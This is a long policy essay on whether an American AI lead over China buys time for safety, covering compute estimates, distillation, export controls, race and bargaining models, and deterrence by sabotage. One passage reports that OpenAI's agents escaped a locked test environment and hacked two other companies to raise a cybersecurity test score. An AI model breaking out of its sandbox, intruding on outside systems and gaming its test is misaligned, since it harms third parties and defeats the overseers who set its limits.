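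Other estimates differ, mainly because they count different things. The Huawei comparison covers chips made in one year, so it leaves out American chips that Chinese companies smuggle, buy under licence or rent abroad. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, includes rented chips and still finds that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national ratio at nine to one. The UN panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers give a ratio of five to one. All of these estimates show a large American advantage, but the highest ratio is more than three times the lowest, which matters for predicting how many months the lead is.

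Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but IFP's estimates allow a rough check. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. It thinks China recovers about half of that lead through distillation, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measures. Stopping all distillation would therefore bring the lead to about the bottom of Anthropic's range. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each is worth a little over three months. A 24-month lead, the top of the range, would then require about 170 times as much compute as China has, while an 11-fold advantage would be worth about 11 months.

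Anthropic would reply that past trends understate how much compute will matter. It expects that as AI does more of the work of AI research, the side with more computers will discover better methods faster and use them to extend its lead. If that is right, the lead could grow even if the ratio of chips did not. But there is little evidence yet for this prediction, because the process is only beginning, and little for IFP's estimate of distillation either.

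Kimi K3 is the critics' best example. Its maker, Moonshot, has only about 300 employees, yet early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that the whole Western strategy is based on the assumption that computing power determines capability, and that Moonshot had to find more efficient methods because computing power was scarce. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, largely agreed about the quality of Moonshot's research. But Patel added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute it used, so the model's success does not show that compute is unimportant. Somaia also distinguished between making a frontier model and running it for customers, which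 a small company may not be able to afford. A shortage of chips could still hold China back in adoption and distribution, even if clever research can shrink a lead in capability.

Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner. Anthropic answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and has made little progress. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* partly supports both sides. Huawei's newest system for linking chips moves data less than half as fast as Nvidia's, and China still faces major bottlenecks, but its hardware is catching up. If that continues, the controls will become less useful, although that may not matter much to people who expect the decisive period to come before 2028.

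### How a lead shrinks

A rival can catch up by doing its own research or by using work the leader has already done. Export controls can block some of these routes much better than others.

| Route | What the rival gains | What export controls can do |
|---|---|---|
| Published research and shared ideas | Methods it can rebuild for itself | Very little |
| Open weights | A finished model to download | Nothing once the file is public |
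| Distillation | Answers from a better model to train on | Limit the chips available for the training |
| Theft of model weights | A copy of a closed model | Limit the chips available to run the copy |
| Chip smuggling | Banned chips, bought through middlemen | Make the trade a crime, if officials can catch the smugglers |
| Renting chips abroad | Use of chips that never enter China | A great deal, if the rules cover remote use as well as sales |
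| Licensed chip sales | Chips bought with American approval | Set the number and quality of chips sold |

Ideas are the hardest to contain because people carry them from one company to another, and sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to reproduce it. Soon after OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it.

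Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, has attracted the most attention in 2026. American companies increasingly improve their models by trial and error, which takes enormous amounts of compute. A rival that distils the finished model can skip some of that work. DeepSeek demonstrated the effect with its own models, using 800,000 examples from its strongest model to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which describes this experiment, also reports Anthropic's claim that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

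Researchers disagree about how much China gains from distillation. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without it, which is close to IFP's result. But *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by an author at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point, and that the large improvements come later, from the developer's own trial-and-error training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the benefits very uneven and most uses harmless. Distillation can quickly give a developer a skill it lacks, but much of the rest is routine data cleaning. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought Kimi K3's results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone".

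The companies can do more about distillation than the chip controls can. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and tries to detect customers who are collecting answers in bulk. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the amount of data taken by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear, but it will be a better test of the measures than Anthropic's own figures.

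Chips are physical objects, so governments have more control over them, but the rules have had large gaps. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance didn't need to smuggle chips because they trained their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The American government also chooses to license sales to China. Anthropic opposes these sales and quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said that the effect of supplying restricted chips to China would be "huge, really huge".

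The Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting in the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware describes reports that Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, then delayed its releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. These reports are some of the most direct evidence that export controls slow Chinese developers down, but they do not show by how many months, particularly since American companies were making distillation harder at about the same time.

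### What a delay does to the lead

Whether a government could delay for safety work and still stay ahead depends on how its lead is being lost as well as on how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader is seven months ahead and delays its next model by three months for safety work. During the delay, copying gives the rival two extra months of progress. Each side otherwise makes one month of progress per month, so the lead shrinks to two months, compared with four if there were no copying.

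| What happens during the three months | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader stops development, and the rival gains two extra months by copying | 0 months | 5 months | 7 + 0 − 5 = 2 months |
| The leader stops development, and copying is already part of the rival's normal speed | 0 months | 3 months | 7 + 0 − 3 = 4 months |
| The leader continues development but releases nothing, so the rival has nothing new to copy | 3 months | 1 month | 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months |

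Real estimates of China's lag already include the benefits of copying. Subtracting both the delay and the copying, which leaves two months, therefore counts those benefits twice unless China copies more than usual during the delay. A delay in release may not shrink the lead at all, and ChinaTalk argues that it would probably preserve the true gap and might even widen it. The nine-month result is optimistic, however, because it assumes that the rival learns nothing more from older models, stolen files or researchers who change jobs.

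tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore want researchers to estimate what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The usual measurements could even hide the change. If the leader stopped for three months and its lead fell from seven months to four, the rival would by then have matched a model that the leader had built seven months earlier. An index that works like Epoch's would still show a seven-month lag, although the rival would need only four more months to match the leader's best model.

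## Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a technological lead value it partly because it gives developers and governments time for safety. A developer far enough ahead can test a new model for months and still release it first. If its closest rival is one month behind, it must either test less or give up first place. Governments face a similar choice when they regulate. A country well ahead can adopt rules that slow its companies down and still keep its lead, while a country barely ahead may fear losing the lead if it adopts any such rule.

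Time matters because safety researchers need capable models to study. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with a simple framework by Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "safety range" is the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and the developer is safe as long as this stays above the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and ordinary AI research raises capability. If capability is about to overtake the safety range, the developer has to hold back. Racing shortens the time researchers have with models at each level, so they learn less before the next level arrives.

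The argument for a lead also assumes that close competition pushes developers to cut corners, and that developers with a comfortable lead would use it to work on safety rather than to make profits or get further ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

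A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds the other side winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by setting its own safety more than Δ lower. Its best winning choice is therefore just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The rival will undercut the leader when

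s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

If the leader chooses more safety than Δ/e, the rival will undercut it, and the leader will then cut its own precautions slightly to get back in front. This repeats until the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, where the rival no longer gains by going lower. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader ends up at the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

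With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4. At that level, the rival would get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by holding back, so the rival has no reason to cut safety further.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
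| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 per cent |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

These leads are measured in units of safety rather than months. A lead of 0.2 is just enough to make up for 0.2 of extra safety, and nobody knows how to convert China's lag into those units.

In the model, halving enmity improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead, until the leader reaches full safety. Both sides of the dispute can therefore cite it. Supporters of a coalition first can point to the value of a larger lead, which they hope to gain through export controls. Those who want to include China from the start can argue for reducing enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing by building trust between nations, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would not improve safety, so it matters a great deal whether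 export controls make China more hostile.

Armstrong and colleagues assume every team has the same level of enmity, but their derivation uses only the rival's. If the United States leads, its safety therefore depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be, not on how bad Washington thinks a Chinese one would be. Amodei's promise to share the benefits of AI could help, but only if China expected to receive some of them.

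Knowing more about a rival's capability can make disaster more likely. Suppose that two teams have an enmity of 1 and that each has a random capability between 0 and 0.6. The average chance of disaster is 80 per cent if they know each other's capabilities, and 70 per cent if they know nobody's, including their own. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing has to plan for an average race. This counts against the hope that better measurements of the gap will calm the competition. However, Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

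### What the model leaves out

In the model, the lead is fixed before the teams choose their precautions, and nobody can steal or copy anything. Unlike a real lead, it therefore cannot shrink or grow during a delay.

The teams choose only once, whereas real developers release new models every few months. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses a race of many rounds, in which careless developers move faster and spend less than careful ones. A developer that takes precautions half the time risks disaster only half the time. Repetition could also make cooperation easier, because a developer that cheats in one round has to face the others in the next.

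In that version, a disaster harms only the careless developer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it harms everyone equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. Which assumption is better depends on the danger. A company whose model leaks its customers' data suffers much of the damage itself, but a pandemic created with AI would spread to careful countries too.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Some governments may be close to that. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses a race in which players keep going however large the shared catastrophe would be. If a state thinks coming second would bring unlimited losses, dismantling safeguards to go faster can seem rational.

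The model also omits how a country gains its lead. If the United States widened its lead by developing AI faster, it would reach dangerous capabilities sooner and leave its own researchers less time at each level of capability. If it instead slowed China down, through chip controls or by making copying harder, it would avoid both effects. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei concedes part of this point about his own company, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

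### A company's promise to use its lead

Anthropic's own rules now reflect the argument about leads. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that commitment and made its promises depend on what competitors do.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic makes new promises about when it will delay developing and releasing a "highly capable" model. This means, roughly, a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we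 no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can show that its own risks are contained, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless, which is the situation that worries people most about a race.

Anthropic's explanation is that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could have forced Anthropic to take very costly precautions or even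 pause, so it had an incentive not to admit this. Anthropic kept its reasoning about competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July.

The policy is good evidence that a leading developer expects to behave much as the model predicts, more cautiously when it is ahead than when it is not. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would delay, because the company decides for itself whether its lead is significant and can change the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who pushed for the February revision, says that Anthropic could always change the policy, but accepts that the company had given many people the impression of a binding promise.

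Anthropic also measures its lead against all competitors, including American ones. Its promise to delay would not apply if OpenAI were one month behind, even if every Chinese company were years behind.

### Rivals in the same country

American companies are therefore also racing each other. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes the frontier as dominated by two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chip controls can widen these companies' lead over their Chinese competitors, but they don't widen the lead of either company over the other.

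More competitors generally mean smaller leads. In the example with capabilities between 0 and 0.6, the gap between the top two teams averages 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. If enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Enmity between two companies in one country may be lower than between the US and Chinese governments, but the companies also compete for customers, staff and investors.

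Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. They might all prefer to slow down together, but each would gain by continuing while the others slowed. A law that bound all of them could solve this problem and let American companies use the time that their country's lead over China provides. Without such a law, or an agreement among the companies, each could still be afraid to pause even for a week, despite a national lead of seven months.

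More than 1,200 people who work at these companies have asked for help with this in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), it urges the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. They were not asking for an immediate one. OpenAI took a similar position in a company statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It expected that AI development might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and it wanted the US government to lead the work.

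By then OpenAI already had a reason to stop some of its own work. On 21 July it had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it reports in *Path to Astra*. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

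These pauses are evidence that close competition does not always prevent caution, since two direct competitors both stopped some of their work. But they stopped after accidents, not because either was comfortably ahead. The August pauses were also short enough that neither company risked much, so they do not show that a company would wait a year while its main rival kept working.

### Amodei's extra year or two

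On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a much longer slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind over the preceding months. First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed him, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

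By "pacing" Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it, not that developers stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

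Amodei's plan has three steps. The first is to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic has already agreed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this might break competition law, so he wants the government's help. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column, describes his request as an antitrust waiver. The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. The column lists four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei thinks an agreement to pause is "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

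He also wants to "keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies have room to slow down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he backed chip controls and protections against copying, much as Anthropic had in May. The New Indian Express columnist sees a tension in asking the United States to both slow down and widen its lead. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States, but they conflict if China reacts to the controls by racing harder.

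The column also describes a newer model of the race, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The institute is not neutral, as it organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful than it had thought, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of AI's dangers with Beijing could do more for safety than export controls would. Chips matter more in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a larger lead directly raises the leader's safety.

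Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call on the day he published it. All three run companies that compete at or near the frontier. A slowdown that applied to everyone would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others, and it might also protect the leading companies from newer competitors. Anthropic's planned share sale also gave it a reason to look responsible, though slower progress could reduce the revenue that investors expect.

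If China did not slow down as well, a 12-month delay would turn a seven-month American lead into a five-month lag. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose less ground than that, because it estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. It also notes that each improvement in AI takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up much of its compute falls back less than one might expect. If doubling compute is worth a little over three months, as the Institute for Progress' estimates imply, giving up half of it would set a company back by only about that long. ChinaTalk concludes that American rules could slow development without an agreement with China, and that the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

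Even a 14-month lead would not cover two years, though, and some researchers think two years is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since no plausible American lead is that long, he expects a deal with China will be necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. In the essay Lifland was answering, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

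This disagreement matters more to the order of agreements than the exact size of the lead does. If a few months of testing are enough, a coalition could do it within its existing lead. If safety takes a year or two, the coalition would need a longer lead than it has now, or would at least need China to slow down when American companies do. If it takes many years, no coalition without China could provide the time. But both men are making judgements, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to estimate how long the research will take.

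### The reply that a slowdown helps China

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within three days. According to The New Indian Express, he insisted that whoever wins AI wins and called fear of AI a "hoax". The paper also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". In the race model, this is close to an enmity of 1. It is also direct evidence about whether a government would use a lead for safety, since the Trump administration has the lead and wants to extend it.

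Critics had already made a similar argument against the employees' statement. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that an agreement with China would slow only the United States, because outsiders could not verify it. The newsletter compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement. By its account, the United States promised immediate cuts under that agreement, while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. Satellites can detect emissions, but not how far an AI system has progressed.

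This objection is strongest against a treaty that limits the rate of AI progress, since a data centre training a new model may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. It is weaker against a slowdown within the United States, which needs no promise from China. How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much China relies on following it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan accept that verification is not ready. They describe possible methods, including chips that report what code they are running and meters that infer a data centre's work from its power consumption, but estimate that barely 50 people worldwide are working on them. They recommend paying for more of this research while extending the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, though they are not certain that limiting the pace of AI progress would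 do more good than harm.

Technology companies have also used the argument about China for purposes that have little to do with safety. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sought military contracts, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Their commercial interests do not make the warning false, and Amodei makes a version of it while asking for stricter rules. But companies used fear of China to argue against regulation years before anyone could measure a gap between American and Chinese frontier models, so a larger gap might not persuade them to accept a slowdown.

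## Whether a lead brings a rival to the table or provokes it

If making advanced AI safe takes longer than any lead the United States can get, it will eventually need an agreement with China. Supporters of a coalition of democracies think a lead would help the United States get one. A state that is behind has more to fear from further competition, so it should value a deal more and accept terms closer to the leader's. Anthropic relies on this leverage argument when it says that engagement with China works best from a large lead.

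Critics think a lead could make an agreement less likely. China might respond by racing harder, or even attacking the projects that threaten it, and the United States might see no reason to bargain with a rival it was beating.

### What leverage requires

A standard bargaining model, published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, helps show when a lead is useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal between the United States and China is worth 10 in total, which they can divide however they like. Neither will accept less than it expects to get without a deal, so each gets that amount and they split the rest equally.

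| American lead | US without a deal | China without a deal | Left to split | US with a deal | China with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate | 5 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Large | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 | 1.5 |

A moderate lead raises the American share from 5 to 7, which is still 2 more than the United States would have without a deal. A large lead raises its share to 8.5, but that is only 0.5 more than it would have without one. A government in that position might decide that the gain does not justify even a small risk of Chinese cheating.

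If American leaders came to believe that racing could cause an accident disastrous for them too, the value they place on having no deal might fall from 8 to 4. The two sides would then have 5 to split, and the United States would gain 2.5 by agreeing.

The model assumes that both sides keep their promises and agree about what would happen without a deal. In practice, leverage works only if China wants what the deal offers, doubts that it can catch up, and believes that the United States will restrain itself after signing.

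China may not want what the coalition would offer. Amodei would share AI's benefits with countries that accept the coalition's standards, but China's models are only months behind, and it can produce many of those benefits itself. It would probably care more about advanced chips, which the coalition plans to withhold.

China still seems to be trying to catch up. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US-government-funded VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can close the gap, which complicates any talks. A supporter of leverage could take this as a reason to widen the lead. But tighter controls may make China more determined to do without American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best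 Washington lets them buy, because they were trying to build their own. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying they are "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in presenting the controls as a success.

China may find American restraint the hardest of these things to believe in. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hoped for "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese leader who read that could reasonably ask what would stop the United States from using its superiority after China had signed an agreement. A larger American lead makes this worry worse, because the United States could do more damage by breaking its word.

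### When a defensive lead looks like a threat

Political scientists call this kind of problem a security dilemma. When one state takes steps to defend itself, another feels threatened and responds in kind. Robert Jervis, who gave the classic account in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI models that find flaws in software fit this description well. The owner of such a model can use it to repair its own computers or to break into someone else's, and a rival cannot tell which the owner intends.

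Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He may well be sincere, but the leading American models would also be the best ones for attacking China, so Chinese officials have reason to respond by speeding up their own AI development.

The terms of an agreement could create a similar problem. If both countries froze their AI at its present level, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted, so its leaders would have a reason to catch up before signing. States have sometimes accepted such terms. In 1922 Japan signed a naval treaty that allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but in 1934 it announced that it would withdraw. A country that is ahead can apparently get its rival to sign, but the rival may stop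 complying once it thinks it can do better.

### A bid for dominance and the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a rival to respond to a lead much more forcefully than by speeding up its own research. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, so he stood to gain from the military use of AI that the paper recommends.

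Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, would threaten its rivals because it could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The rivals would therefore disable the project before the state could finish it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking one another.

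The rivals could start with spying and then move to covert sabotage, such as getting an insider to tamper with training data. The Stuxnet computer worm similarly damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, they could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort they could fire missiles at it. The leader would struggle to protect itself. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still do damage.

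Hendrycks and colleagues use this reasoning against an American Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission on China had recommended. They think China would react before such a project was finished, since satellites could easily spot it. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that are meant to trigger it and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They only briefly mention an international project like the one in the 1946 Baruch Plan for atomic energy.

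The paper does not argue against being ahead, since it also recommends making more chips in the United States and controlling where advanced chips go. But it says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, a coalition can gain only so much by extending its lead, because at some point China would turn to sabotage rather than offer concessions. Nobody knows where that point is, or whether the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants would be beyond it.

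One weakness of the theory is that it requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats both abilities as conditions for stability. It gives three precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. But Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the countries that sabotaged them, and Germany was already at war. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether China would risk attacking a nuclear superpower in peacetime.

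Better defences could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI projects became hard to hack or infiltrate, the only way left to threaten them would be a missile strike, and a government might have to choose quickly between starting a war and accepting defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

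Deciding when to act would also be difficult. A nuclear test is a clear event, but companies automate AI research gradually, while selling ordinary products. Hendrycks and colleagues count setting thresholds for action among the problems that have no purely technical solution. They suggest that governments explain their escalation ladders in advance, keep data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. So even this theory, which relies mainly on deterrence, requires some talks between Washington and Beijing.

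### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper doesn't defend either belief, but argues that anyone who holds both should conclude that racing is a mistake.

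If advanced AI would give one country a decisive advantage, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence, since it could destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They might then risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up fighting, although its players did not face real retaliation.

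The American lead will not last if China can steal the project's results, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. China might hold back if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but the race would then have to be very close, which would leave little time for testing. This conflicts with the hope that a lead will buy time for safety, because a lead long enough for careful testing may also be long enough to frighten China.

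Katzke and Futerman also think such a race would make losing control of AI more likely. Superintelligence would be decisive only if it improved too fast for any other country to keep up, and that speed would leave safety researchers the least time. Even a project that kept control of its AI would give a few people enormous power over their own country, perhaps enough for a coup, so they doubt that an American victory would preserve American democracy.

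They compare the choice to a trust dilemma, a game in which each side likes joint restraint best but does not want to be the only one holding back. Their table appears to swap the two unequal payoffs, so the figures below follow their written explanation instead.

| One state's payoff | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. A state that also holds back can expect 10p, and a state that races can expect 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9, so a state would need to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification would be enough.

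A lead can raise that threshold for the leader. Suppose the leader expects to win most races, and so values racing alone at 6 and racing against its rival at 5. It would then hold back only if 10p > 6p + 5(1 − p), which requires p to be more than 5/9, or about 56 per cent. China's threshold would be unchanged. In this version of the game, the leader is harder to bring to an agreement than its rival. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the leader has overestimated the value of winning, since it might lose control of its own AI, but the leader would first have to be persuaded of that.

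One of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows the same difficulty. If American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, they will build it. They would stop only if the chance of China building it fell below 10 per cent. Verification could lower that chance. A large lead over China could also lower it, at least for a while, and this is the best reply for a supporter of chip controls. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that a country can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

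Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification is easier to question. They draw on work by Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about why arms control is rare. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without learning so much that they endanger the country they are inspecting. This is easiest when a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and little else in the economy depends on it. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects would meet both conditions because they would need the very largest data centres. By 2026, however, companies were also using such data centres to serve ordinary customers. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers spread training across many sites or found methods that need much less compute.

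### Tegmark's criticism of the entente strategy

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, criticised Amodei's entente strategy in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He was defending the position of his institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. He called competition to build AI beyond human control a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but if nobody can control the AI, both countries lose as soon as either builds it. A larger American lead would then only make the disaster happen sooner.

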